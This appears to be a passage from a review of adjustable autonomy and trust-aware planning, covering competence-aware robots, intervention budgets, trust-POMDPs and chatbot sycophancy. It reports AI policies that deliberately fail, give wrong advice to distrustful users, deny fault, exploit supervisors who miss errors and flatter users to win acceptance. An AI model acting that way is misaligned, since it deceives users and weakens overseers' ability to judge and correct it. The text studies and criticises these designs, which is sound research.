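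The designers supply the domain model. The software estimates the response probabilities and $h$ from what happens when it works with the person.

As in the meeting example, the planner's action is a pair $(x, \ell)$. Its state is also a pair, $\bar s = (s, \ell')$, where $\ell'$ is the level of the previous action, which can affect both costs and responses. Opening a door after asking and opening it under supervision are therefore separate options with different results:

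$$
P(s' \mid \bar s, x, \ell) =
\begin{cases}
h(s' \mid s, x) & \ell = 0 \\
P(\text{approve})\, p(s' \mid s, x) + P(\text{disapprove})\,[s' = s] & \ell = 1 \\
P(\text{no override})\, p(s' \mid s, x) + P(\text{override})\, h(s' \mid s, x) & \ell = 2 \\
p(s' \mid s, x) & \ell = 3
\end{cases}
$$

The term $[s' = s]$ equals 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot can open a certain door 95% of the time. The person approves 90% of its requests and overrides 10% of its supervised attempts, and when she overrides, she always opens the door herself. If the robot asks first, it gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and after a refusal it is still in front of the door. If it tries while she watches, the probability is 0.855 + 0.1 = 0.955, because an override also opens the door. If it acts alone, the probability is 0.95.

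The planner then looks for the cheapest way to reach the goal, using only levels that the profile allows:

$$V(\bar s) = \min_{x,\; \ell \in \kappa(s,x)} \Big[ c(\bar s, x, \ell) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid \bar s, x, \ell)\, V(s', \ell) \Big].$$

The cost $c$ combines the cost of the action itself, the cost of operating at the chosen level of autonomy and the cost to the person. In *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) simulate a self-driving car and set the cost to the person at 10 for driving manually, 2 for answering a request, 1 for supervising and 0 when the car acts alone. Refusing a request adds 3 and overriding the car adds 10.

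If the driver overrides a share $q$ of supervised manoeuvres, the average penalty for supervision is therefore $1 + 10q$. With one override in twenty manoeuvres, that is 1.5, which is less than the penalty for asking even if she approves every request. With one override in five, it is 3. If she refused one request in five, the average penalty for asking would be 2.6, plus the penalty for whatever the car does after a refusal.

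Acting alone requires nothing from the human, so the planner will choose it wherever the profile allows it and the domain model predicts no trouble. The profile therefore needs to be restrictive at the start.

In this theory, the system's competence for an action is the level of autonomy that would be best if the system knew exactly how the person would respond. Basich and colleagues expect that in most cases this is the highest level the person would allow. A nervous supervisor who keeps taking over could be an exception, since her overrides might make acting under supervision worse than asking.

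### Gated exploration

Ordinary exploration would try new levels of autonomy at random, which could send a robot across a busy road unsupervised. With gated exploration, a person has to permit each new level first. For a given state and action:

1. The system picks one of its current levels or a neighbouring one at random, favouring levels with lower expected costs.
2. If the profile already allows that level, nothing changes.
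3. Otherwise the system asks the person whether it may use the level.
4. If she agrees, the software adds the level to $\kappa(s, x)$. If she refuses, the profile stays as it was.

Autonomy can therefore rise only one level at a time. In one example, a car is allowed to overtake a parked truck only under supervision. It learns that the driver almost never overrides it in daylight with a clear view and little traffic, so it asks for permission to overtake unsupervised in those conditions. A meeting assistant could likewise ask whether to start declining sales calls without showing the user a draft.

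Basich and colleagues prove that if the starting profile contains only levels the person would accept, the system will never use a level she would refuse, a property they call level-safety. A level-safe system can still do something dangerous if she permits it.

If the starting profile is too strict, the system may never reach the best level of autonomy, while a profile that is too loose gives it more options to search and may let it act alone where it shouldn't. Basich and colleagues recommend a strict profile where failure would be serious, such as at a large junction with pedestrians, and a looser one where testing has shown that the risk is low.

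### The convergence theorem

Basich and colleagues also prove that a system using gated exploration will eventually choose the cheapest level for every action in every state, whatever response probabilities it started with. The proof requires four conditions:

- The person is consistent, so she gives the same response to the same situation apart from occasional errors.
- Her responses are stationary, meaning that their probabilities depend on the current situation and don't change over time.
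- The system keeps encountering every combination of state and action.
- A chain of neighbouring levels leads from the starting profile to the best level, and she would permit every level in the chain.

With enough responses, the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities, so the system can correctly calculate the loss at each level. The permitted chain ensures that it eventually reaches the level with the lowest loss.

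Real users could easily violate these conditions. A user might be happy to let the meeting assistant remove cancelled meetings from her calendar on its own but refuse to sit through a ten-second countdown for each one. If she won't permit level 2, the assistant can't get from level 1 to level 3. Her responses may also change as she gets used to the assistant, and its behaviour can raise or lower her trust.

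Basich and colleagues argue that a person's responses will stabilize once she has seen what the system can do, as long as its abilities stay the same. Early mistakes in her feedback would then stop mattering. They suggest a training period and standard criteria for feedback to speed this up. However, she could also settle into approving everything out of habit. Her responses would still satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the system would converge to the level of autonomy that is optimal for a person who approves everything.

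### Deliveries on a simulated campus

Basich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that carries parcels around a campus. The robot encounters crosswalks with no, light or heavy traffic, and doors in three colours, which mean different things in different buildings. The starting profile allowed only levels 0 and 1 at crosswalks and doors, but allowed the robot to act alone everywhere else.

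In one experiment the robot repeated the same delivery. The table shows the percentage of its actions at each level:

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human does it | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Asks first | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Acts while watched | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acts alone | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |

The robot started by asking for approval for almost half its actions. By episode 25 it was doing many of these under supervision instead, and by episode 150 it had stopped asking and either acted alone or left the action to the human. After about 275 feedback signals, most of them from the early episodes, it was choosing the optimal level of autonomy in nearly all the states it could still reach on its route, and in about 90% of all states.

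When the starting point and destination changed at random, the robot needed about 375 signals and 450 episodes to get close to 100% across the whole campus. In another simulation, a car learned to pass an obstacle in its lane with fewer than 60 signals and eventually did the whole manoeuvre unsupervised.

The human feedback in all these experiments was simulated, so the scores measure how well the system matched the best level for the simulated person's responses, not how often a real robot would have an accident. Part of the increase in unsupervised actions may also have come from the choice of route. The robot could learn to go around a parking lot to avoid crosswalks with poor visibility, and so ask less often without getting any better at crossing roads.

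The 2022 paper varied how reliable the simulated person was. The system needed roughly twice as many responses from a person who was right 80% of the time as from one who was right 90% or 100% of the time, but it still found the best level in every state it could reach. It also did so with a person who started at 60% and improved with each trip. These errors were random, so they average out as responses accumulate, unlike errors that all go in the same direction.

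### When the supervisor misses failures

An illustration with made-up costs shows how such errors can raise autonomy by mistake. Suppose a meeting assistant can either ask before it sends a reply or send it while the user watches. The costs are:

- 1 for asking
- 0.3 for watching
- 4 for each override
- 20 for each failure that nobody notices in time

The assistant gets 10% of replies wrong, and the user notices half of those errors while she is watching. She therefore overrides 5% of replies. From her responses, the assistant learns that acting while watched costs

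$$0.3 + 0.05 \times 4 = 0.5.$$

This is half the cost of asking, so the assistant raises its level of autonomy. But the other 5% of replies are wrong too, and nobody stops them. The true cost is

$$0.3 + 0.05 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 20 = 1.5,$$

so the assistant should have kept asking. More experience wouldn't correct this, because a thousand further replies would only make its estimate of the 5% override rate more precise.

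The calculation can be repeated for users who pay more or less attention:

| Errors the user notices | Learned cost of acting while watched | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 2.30 |

As the user becomes less attentive, acting without asking appears to serve her better but actually serves her worse. She must notice more than 81% of the errors for acting under her supervision to serve her better than asking first.

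This assumes that she catches every error when the assistant asks first. If she reads the drafts carelessly and misses half of the errors there too, the actual average loss from asking is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2. Acting while watched is then the better choice, although both are worse than they appear. To compare the levels correctly, the assistant would have to know how many errors she misses at each one, which it can't learn from her approvals and overrides.

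The next increase in autonomy depends on the domain model. If the model predicts that replies never go wrong, the expected loss from acting alone appears to be zero, and the assistant will ask for permission to act alone. The true expected loss would be 0.1 × 20 = 2. Only the user's refusal could then prevent the increase, and she has missed half of the errors so far. The designers could instead have the assistant treat every override as a failure that would have gone uncorrected without her. It would then estimate the expected loss as 0.05 × 20 = 1 and stay at level 2. A fixed cap on autonomy would also keep it there, but wouldn't correct its estimate.

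Basich and colleagues recognise that, by their definition, a system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". They had in mind someone who underestimates the system and so keeps it at a lower level of autonomy than it could handle. In the illustration, the user overestimates the system, so it ends up at too high a level.

The 2022 paper rules this out by assuming that the human understands the system well enough to prevent any action the system can't perform successfully. This corresponds to the first row of the table, where the learned and true costs are equal. The assumption may be reasonable for a trained safety driver who is watching the road, but it is much less reasonable for an office worker whose screen shows an automatic reply for ten seconds.

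There is still a good argument for relying on human judgement, because a person may know about dangers that the system can't detect, such as black ice on a pavement. The system can stay within the limits she sets without being given the reason. This doesn't help with failures that neither she nor the system can detect.

### When good feedback looks random

The opposite problem arises when a person responds sensibly to something that the software doesn't represent. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* gives the example of a robot that represents a crosswalk only by the number of nearby vehicles. Its supervisor also considers visibility, the time of day and the weather. She may approve one crossing and refuse another that the robot represents identically, so her feedback seems random and the robot keeps relying on her more than it needs to.

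The proposed remedy looks for states where the software can't predict any response with confidence. It then tests whether other sensor data would explain why the responses vary, and adds whatever improves the predictions most. Suppose a person has approved half of a robot's requests to open closed doors and refused the other half. If the robot adds the door's weight to its model, it may find that she approves every request to open a light door and refuses every request to open a heavy one. It can then open the light doors without asking and leave the others to her. The method needs no additional feedback because it reuses existing responses.

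Data from a real self-driving prototype suggest that finding the right information will often be hard. Basich and colleagues compared three kinds of override by two safety drivers with 11 features of the driving situation, which gave 66 correlations. Only two had an absolute value above 0.4, and the strongest was −0.55. The drivers also differed, so a model of one person's overrides might predict another's badly.

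A system that predicts overrides more accurately may not be better at its task. In one of the paper's examples, a car is waiting safely behind an obstacle, and the driver takes over because they feel pressure from the vehicles queuing behind. If the software adds the queue to its model, it will predict this override more accurately, but it may also learn to hand over control in a situation it was handling well.

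### Intervention budgets

In shared control, the person is already acting, and the software has to decide how often to take over. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) trained software copilots for two video games, a Moon-landing game and *Super Mario Bros*. At each step, the copilot receives the player's action and either lets it through or replaces it.

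One of their methods gives the copilot a budget, such as 50 interventions per game. The state includes the number remaining, so the copilot can learn to save interventions for when they matter. When the budget reaches zero, the player's actions always go through, and the copilot loses reward if it still tries to intervene.

Another method has no strict limit and subtracts a penalty $\eta$ from the reward for every intervention. The right penalty depends on the scale of the game's other rewards, which makes it hard to choose by hand. A third version therefore lets the user specify an acceptable rate $m$, for instance 10% of steps, and adjusts the penalty automatically:

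$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \alpha\,(I - m),$$

where $I$ is 1 if the copilot has just intervened and 0 if it hasn't. With $m = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, every intervention raises the penalty by 0.009 and every other step lowers it by 0.001. The two balance when the copilot intervenes in one step out of ten.

The players in the reported tests were programs with typical human weaknesses, such as slow reactions or occasional random moves. The fixed penalty worked best, and in *Super Mario Bros.* it brought the score close to the optimum with interventions in 21% of steps. The budget worked very badly for the player with slow reactions, because its games took many more steps and the interventions ran out. The automatic penalty was the easiest to set up, but it tended to intervene often even when the specified rate was zero, so Tan and colleagues conclude that it can't serve users who want very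 few interventions.

All three methods measure how much the copilot disturbs the player by counting its interventions. The budget limits this number regardless of what the copilot has learned, but a gentle correction uses as much of the budget as an infuriating one.

### Giving control back as a robot improves

In robot training, the software can often check for itself whether a task is going well. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including moving a ring, plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. The policy being trained shared control with two automatic helpers. One steered the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, and the other followed a scripted plan, which could include reopening the gripper and trying again. A scheduler learned which of the three should control the arm in each situation, and it received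 a small penalty for using a helper. A person could take over at any time for safety.

At the start of training, the helpers are much better than the learning policy. A scheduler that always chose the best option could keep using them, so the policy would get no practice and the scheduler would have no data showing whether the policy had improved. The system therefore reserves periods when the policy has to act without help. The policy passes if it finishes the task, or makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row make the next period longer, while straying from the path or a safety stop makes it shorter.

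On the ring task, the learning policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% during training, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88.33%. Across the five tasks, the average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for the best earlier methods. A person controlled the arm for 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% for one of those earlier methods, which relied on a human operator for corrections.

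The automatic helpers took over most of the work that the system saved people, since on average they or a person controlled 56% of the training steps. Lin and colleagues tested the system without the scripted helper on two tasks, and its success rate on both was zero. They didn't test it without the unassisted periods, so it isn't clear how much these contributed.

The results of these tests depend on where the arm moved, so the policy can't pass one just because its supervisor was inattentive. The meeting assistant has no demonstrated path to compare its decisions with. It could check whether a meeting it declined was back on the calendar the next day, but not whether the user would have been better off attending.

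## Policies that predict and change the user's trust

A person's chance of approving or overriding an action depends on both the current situation and what she has seen the system do before, but competence-aware systems assume that only the current situation matters. A user who has watched the meeting assistant decline a meeting with an important client may override its next ten suggestions, including the good ones. Because her trust affects whether she follows the next recommendation, a policy that plans ahead can treat it as part of the state, like the tiredness in the earlier example of daily prompts.

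Software can't observe trust, which researchers usually define as a person's attitude that a system will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. It can observe whether she accepts a recommendation, but trust is only one cause of acceptance.

### A robot that clears a table

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. (This is not the Chen of the YouTube work.) Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object herself. In an early trial, people new to the robot kept stopping it from moving the glass, although it could handle every object.

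The first three rows of the table give the team's reward for each outcome. The last two come from applying the model of when people intervene, described below, to a person who thinks the robot has a 50% or a 90% chance of success.

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance she takes over at 50% confidence | 38% | 73% | 95% |
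| Chance she takes over at 90% confidence | 29% | 20% | 14% |

The model has two parts. In the first, trust is a number $\theta$ from 1 to 7 that changes after each attempt. Its new value follows a normal distribution with mean

$$\alpha_e\,\theta + \beta_e,$$

where $e$ is what happened, such as "the robot dropped the can", and $\alpha_e$ and $\beta_e$ are constants fitted to data. In the second part, trust determines the person's confidence $b$ that the robot will succeed with object $j$, and her confidence determines whether she lets it continue:

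$$b = S(m_j\theta + n_j), \qquad P(\text{lets it continue}) = S\big(b\,r_{\text{success}} + (1-b)\,r_{\text{failure}}\big).$$

Here $S(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, $m_j$ and $n_j$ are constants for each object, and the two rewards come from the table. For the glass, the last bracket equals $12b - 9$, so she is more likely than not to let the robot continue when her confidence is above 75%.

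Chen and colleagues fitted the constants to data from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene and rated their trust after each object. Successes raised trust, and failures lowered it, especially when it had been high. A model that included trust predicted interventions slightly better than one that didn't (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4). This is modest support for including trust, because that model also had more constants to adjust.

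The robot can't observe trust directly, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The robot keeps a probability for each trust level and updates these probabilities after every response. Risky actions reveal more about trust than safe ones do. Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to have 50% or 90% confidence. If she lets it take a bottle, the probability of the higher confidence rises only to 53%, because most people would allow that anyway. If she lets it take the can, the probability rises to 75%, and if she lets it take the glass, to 95%.

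### Bottles before the wine glass

A short-sighted policy attempts the objects with the largest rewards first, so it starts with the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP policy starts with the bottles and leaves the glass until last. At 50% confidence, the person lets the robot take the glass only 5% of the time, so the average reward for an attempt is about 0.14 even if the robot never drops anything. At 90% confidence, it is about 2.6. For a bottle, the same rise in confidence adds less than 0.1. The robot therefore loses little by attempting the bottles while trust is low, and each success makes the person more likely to let it take the glass.

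Chen and colleagues compared the policies in an online experiment with 201 people, who watched videos, and a laboratory experiment in which 20 people worked with a real robot. The robot always succeeded. With the trust-POMDP policy, people took over less often:

| Experiment | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 54% fewer interventions | 31% fewer |
| Real robot | 100% fewer | 71% fewer |

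The teams' total reward was also significantly higher in both experiments. However, average trust didn't differ significantly between the policies, perhaps because an early success with the glass raises trust more than a late one. The benefit came from users trusting the robot enough by the time it reached for the glass. A fixed rule of starting with the easiest objects might have worked just as well, but the experiments didn't test one.

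### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then changed the problem so that the robot drops the glass 90% of the time. If the person lets it try, the expected reward is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, whereas taking over gives 0, so the team now does better if she doesn't trust the robot with the glass.

They also gave the robot the option of failing deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The best policy starts with the can to test the person's trust. If she intervenes, the robot infers that her trust is low and goes on to the glass. If she lets it continue, the robot infers that her trust is high, deliberately fails with the bottles, and reaches for the glass only when she is likely to stop it.

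If the robot fails with all three bottles, it gives up at most 0.9 in reward. That is worthwhile if the chance that she lets the robot take the glass falls by more than 0.9/7.8, or about 12 percentage points. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the chance would have to fall by about 38 points.

Chen and colleagues computed and simulated this policy but didn't test it on people. Their model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, so trust depends only on how able it seems. A person who noticed that the robot was dropping bottles on purpose might stop trusting it because of the deception, which the model doesn't include. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat (2024) found in simulations that trust also depends on whether the robot's values match the person's, especially when the task is risky.

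The justification for deliberate failure is that the arm can't speak, but it also had no way to leave an object for the person. If it could, leaving her the glass would guarantee a result of 0, the best possible for that object, and it would have no reason to drop the bottles. Asking for help is another honest option. *When To Seek Help* (2024) describes a robot that collects objects and uses an estimate of its supervisor's trust to decide when to ask for help. In experiments with people, it outperformed a policy that ignored trust, and people trusted it more afterwards.

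### Wrong advice for a distrustful user

A planner's assumptions about people can also make deception useful to it. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and advises the person whether to wear gear that protects her but slows her down.

Her trust depends on two running totals, $\alpha$ for good experiences and $\beta$ for bad ones, and its average value is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A correct recommendation adds 10 to $\alpha$, and a wrong one adds 20 to $\beta$, since failures usually affect trust more than successes. If $\alpha$ starts at 50 and $\beta$ at 100, her average trust is 0.33. One correct recommendation would raise it to 0.375, and one wrong one would instead lower it to 0.29.

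The probability that she follows the advice equals her trust. Guo and colleagues compared two models of what she does otherwise:

- Under the disuse model, she ignores the robot and relies on an intelligence report that she received before the mission.
- Under the reverse-psychology model, she does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Under the second model, the robot can reduce the average loss by giving wrong advice. With the weights in the simulation, if there is a threat, the combined loss from injury and delay is 61 if the user wears the gear and 110 if she doesn't. If there is no threat, the loss is 50 with the gear and 6 without it. When the robot is 90% sure of a threat, wearing the gear therefore has an average loss of about 60, and going without it about 100. If her trust is 0.33 and the robot recommends the gear, she wears it a third of the time, and the average loss is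 86. If the robot recommends against the gear, she wears it two thirds of the time, and the average loss is 73.

The wrong advice will probably prove wrong, which lowers the user's trust further and makes her more likely to do the opposite of the next piece of wrong advice. The planner deceives her without being told to, because in this model a user who reliably does the opposite is as useful as one who reliably obeys, and low trust is quicker to reach than high trust because failures count twice as much as successes.

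The remedy was a trust-seeking reward,

$$R_t(k) = R_m(k) + \lambda(k)\,\mathbb{1}(\text{trust gained at site } k),$$

where $R_m$ is the mission reward, $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the bonus $\lambda(k) = 80/(1+e^{0.5k})$ shrinks as the mission goes on. In the simulation, the robot earned the bonus when its advice matched what was at the site. At the first site the bonus is about 30. In the example, honest advice earns it 90% of the time and wrong advice 10%, an advantage of 24, which outweighs the 13 points gained by misleading her at that site. At the last site the bonus is only 0.04, so misleading her is still the better choice there, as the computed policies confirmed.

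The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions that started with trust of 0.33 and an accurate robot. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What the robot assumes about a distrustful user | What she really does | Reward | Mission score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | Mission only | −768 | 0.22 |
| The opposite | The opposite | With trust bonus | −833 | 0.35 |
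| The opposite | Uses her own judgement | Mission only | −809 | 0.22 |
| The opposite | Uses her own judgement | With trust bonus | −763 | 0.35 |
| Uses her own judgement | Uses her own judgement | Mission only | −711 | 0.48 |

The bonus worsened the mission score by 65 points when the assumption of reverse psychology was correct. When the assumption was false, the robot misled someone who was simply ignoring it, and the bonus recovered about half of the resulting loss. The bonus made almost no difference to the score when trust started at 0.67.

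The simulation involved no human subjects. The evidence for reverse psychology comes from studies of how people treat one another, so the simulation doesn't show whether people would treat a robot this way. The more general risk is that a planner exploits anything in its model of the user, including errors. Under the disuse model, the robot had no reason to mislead the user, because it treated its own sensors as more accurate than the user's report. When Guo and colleagues reversed that assumption, the planner assigned a higher value to low trust, since the user was then better off ignoring the robot.

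### Safe choices that earn more autonomy

Altshuler and Sarne (2018), in *Modeling Assistant's Autonomy Constraints as a Means for Improving Autonomous Assistant-Agent Design*, tested a related idea on people, measuring autonomy by how much money they entrusted to a software agent. Participants had $100 in virtual funds and 20 rounds. In each round they chose how much to give the agent, which invested it all in one of eight stocks. They saw the profit or loss but not which stock the agent had picked. The agent took a 0.2% commission on the amount it received, whether or not the investment made money.

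One agent always bought the stock with the highest expected return. The other agent was adaptive and chose the stock with the highest sum of the expected return and the fraction of her funds that the user would probably hand over in the next round. To predict that fraction, the researchers trained a standard machine-learning model on 7,546 decisions by 495 people who had played with an agent that picked stocks at random. The most useful inputs included the last five returns and the last five fractions handed over.

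A further 679 people played with one of the two agents, using one of two sets of stocks:

| Share of funds handed over | Highest-return agent | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| First set of stocks | 54% | 64% |
| Second set, with more variable returns | 41% | 77% |

Users of the adaptive agent also made more profit with both sets. The share of users who said they were satisfied roughly doubled with the first set and at least tripled with the second.

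The adaptive agent accepts lower expected returns in the early rounds. It begins with safer stocks, which seldom produce an alarming loss, and moves to riskier, more profitable ones as the user becomes more willing to invest. With hypothetical returns, a stock that earns 10% on 41% of her funds adds 4.1% to her wealth, while one that earns 7% on 77% adds 5.4%. If the agent can later buy the first stock and still receive 77%, she gains 7.7%. The balance between returns and autonomy matters, because in preliminary trials an agent that optimized only for autonomy kept buying the safest stock and earned poor returns.

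The participants benefited because they had been too cautious, cutting the agent's funds after losses caused by bad luck rather than bad decisions. But good results with safe stocks are weak evidence of how an agent will do with risky ones, and users couldn't see when it switched to those. An agent that went on to choose badly could get users to trust it with more money in the same way, and it would still collect its commission. The limit on the agent's funds works like an autonomy profile, except that the agent chooses its actions partly to get the limit raised.

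### Calibrating trust or managing appearances

Viewed favourably, these policies calibrate trust, meaning they match it to the system's true reliability. This keeps people from refusing a capable robot's help or letting an incapable one break glasses. The unfavourable view is that the same calculation rewards a system for looking reliable whenever that is easier than being reliable.

The work of Chen and colleagues supports both readings. Besides the policy that maximised team reward, they computed one that maximised trust in the robot that usually drops the glass. Under this second policy, the robot reaches for the glass first, because early on the person is likely to take over and so won't see it fail. If she doesn't take over, failing early is still better, since trust has further to fall once it has risen. This policy averaged a reward of −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the policy that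 maximised reward, so someone who saw only the trust ratings would prefer the policy with the lower reward.

Whether a policy calibrates trust or manages appearances depends on whether it moves trust towards or away from true reliability, and on whether the user knows what it is doing. Moving the bottles first passes the first test, because the robot could carry the glass. Misleading a distrustful user fails both tests. Deliberately dropping bottles makes the person's confidence in the robot more accurate for the glass but less accurate for the bottles, which the robot handles well. The model cannot capture this harm because it represents trust in the whole robot as one number, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

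The second test matters even when the first goes well. A user who knows that an agent started with its safest stocks can discount the early results. If she doesn't know, the policy has made that judgement for her, and she can't correct it if the policy's estimate of its own reliability is wrong. Deliberate mistakes can also serve the user. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that organisations secretly insert errors into AI assistance to find out whether their staff catch them, similar to the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted for its testers. In these drills, the people responsible for the system plan the errors to measure over-reliance, and the policy gains no reward from them.

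Some designs make the user's trust part of the goal. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), Yu, Dong and colleagues had a self-driving car choose routes so that the driver's trust never fell below 2 on a seven-point scale and was probably at least 6 on arrival. In a simulator with 21 drivers, these routes met all the requirements 85% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the shortest routes. Requiring a minimum level of trust may prevent needless takeovers. But the requirement for high trust on arrival doesn't depend on how well the car drives, and a planner could meet it by avoiding roads where the driver would see the car perform poorly.

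A better target would be the harm that misplaced trust does. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure miscalibration as the reward that a team loses by following the wrong opinions:

$$T = \sum_t \big[R(o_t^*) - r(o_t)\big],$$

where $R(o_t^*)$ is the reward for the best opinion on decision $t$ and $r(o_t)$ is the reward for the one the team followed. Their bandit learns when to recommend trusting each opinion. On three existing sets of human decisions, its choices would have earned 10–38% more than people did, but no live users saw its recommendations. The measure also counts losses that have little to do with trust, such as questions that both the person and the AI got wrong. And it requires an answer key.

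### Experiments with people in 2025 and 2026

In recent experiments, people do respond to attempts to manage their trust, though not always to their benefit. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, had people choose whether to send a simulated hospital robot to deliver medicine by itself or to steer it themselves. After a failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. From the choices of 16 participants, the researchers estimated how each kind affected trust:

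| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of fault | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

A policy rewarded for how often people send the robot alone would deny fault when trust was high and give a long explanation when trust was low, whatever had caused the failure. In this experiment, that would have harmed the participants, because sending the robot alone earned fewer points on average than steering it by hand. A successful delivery by the robot alone earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so at its success rate of 75% it averaged 12.5 points. Steering it by hand earned 30, which the robot alone could match only with a success rate of about 87%. Yet participants with high trust sent it alone at least 91% of the time. Mangalindan and colleagues advise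 against denial when the robot is at fault. The differences between the messages' effects are uncertain because the experiment had only 16 participants.

Human drivers learn to exploit a self-driving car that always gives way. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) tested three ways for a car to merge in front of a person in a driving simulator. One was predictable, one kept the person unsure whether the car would yield, and one switched between these modes based on how recent merges had gone. Each of the 30 participants encountered each version 20 times. People gave way more to the unpredictable version than to the predictable one, but their median trust rating was 2 out of 7 for the unpredictable version and 5 for the predictable one. They gave way to the switching version about as much as to the unpredictable one, and rated their trust in it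 at 3.

The planner rejects manoeuvres that it predicts will be too risky, but within that limit the unpredictable mode earns its reward by keeping the driver uncertain. This is the opposite of calibration, even if it prevents drivers from taking advantage of the car. The driver is also not the car's user, so she bears the discomfort while the user merges faster.

The most encouraging results come from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), which tested an assistant that adapts to users' trust. Doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. When the trust that users reported after each question was below 5 out of 10, the adaptive assistant added reasons for its answer, and when it was above 8, the assistant added reasons why the answer might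 be wrong.

In tests with doctors and with members of the public answering science questions, both changes reduced mistaken reliance. With a real language model as the assistant, accuracy at moments of very low or very high trust rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Explanations helped less when the assistant always showed them, and they made the doctors less accurate. A ten-second pause for the user to think when trust was high also improved decisions. Decisions didn't improve when, at moments of low trust, users saw a ten-second message saying the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra work.

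These interventions depended on users reporting their trust after every question, which few would do at work. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from past interactions instead, their best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the trust users reported, and no method reliably detected very low or very high trust. An assistant that relied on such estimates would often argue against its own good advice or reinforce its bad advice. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust, but none of their experiments compares users who know this with users who don't.

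## How rewarding acceptance can work against the user

The robots and assistants in the last section influenced people's trust because their designers had included trust in the model. A policy rewarded only for acceptance can also learn to influence its users. Users may accept what pleases them now and be worse off later. The policy may learn which users it can manipulate, and it may change what users want so that they become easier to please. Live products and experiments with people show that users reward flattery, but the evidence for targeted manipulation and changed preferences comes almost entirely from simulations.

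### Two answers to the same question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her report is ready to send to a client. The chatbot can call it excellent or point out a weak argument.

| Answer | Chance that she accepts it | Average benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 90% | 0.2 |
| Candid | 60% | 0.5 |

A policy rewarded only for acceptance receives a reward of 0.9 for flattery and 0.6 for candour, so training moves it towards flattery. The acceptance rate rises by half, but the user's average benefit falls from 0.5 to 0.2. More data wouldn't correct this, because the reward doesn't include the user's benefit.

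Most companies combine several rewards. If acceptance has a weight of $w$ and a good measure of benefit has a weight of $1-w$, the scores are

$$\text{flattering: } 0.9w + 0.2(1-w), \qquad \text{candid: } 0.6w + 0.5(1-w).$$

The candid answer scores higher as long as $w$ is below one half. Suppose $w$ is 0.45 and two teams each make a change that adds 0.04. With either change alone, $w$ is 0.49 and the policy still gives the candid answer, but together they raise $w$ to 0.53, and the policy switches to flattery.

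Users can also accept recommendations that don't benefit them even when no flattery is involved. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, give the example of someone who follows a recommendation to a popular restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and leaves wishing she had gone to a nearby café. They define the net benefit as the enjoyment minus the time, money and effort of getting there. One of their rules allows a recommendation only if the net benefit is probably not negative. Another allows it only if the user can expect to lose little compared with her best alternative. Both rules need estimates of how much she will enjoy the evening and how much time, money and effort the trip will take, which a record of accepted recommendations doesn't contain.

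### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is usually called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The two small changes in the example above have a similar combined effect.

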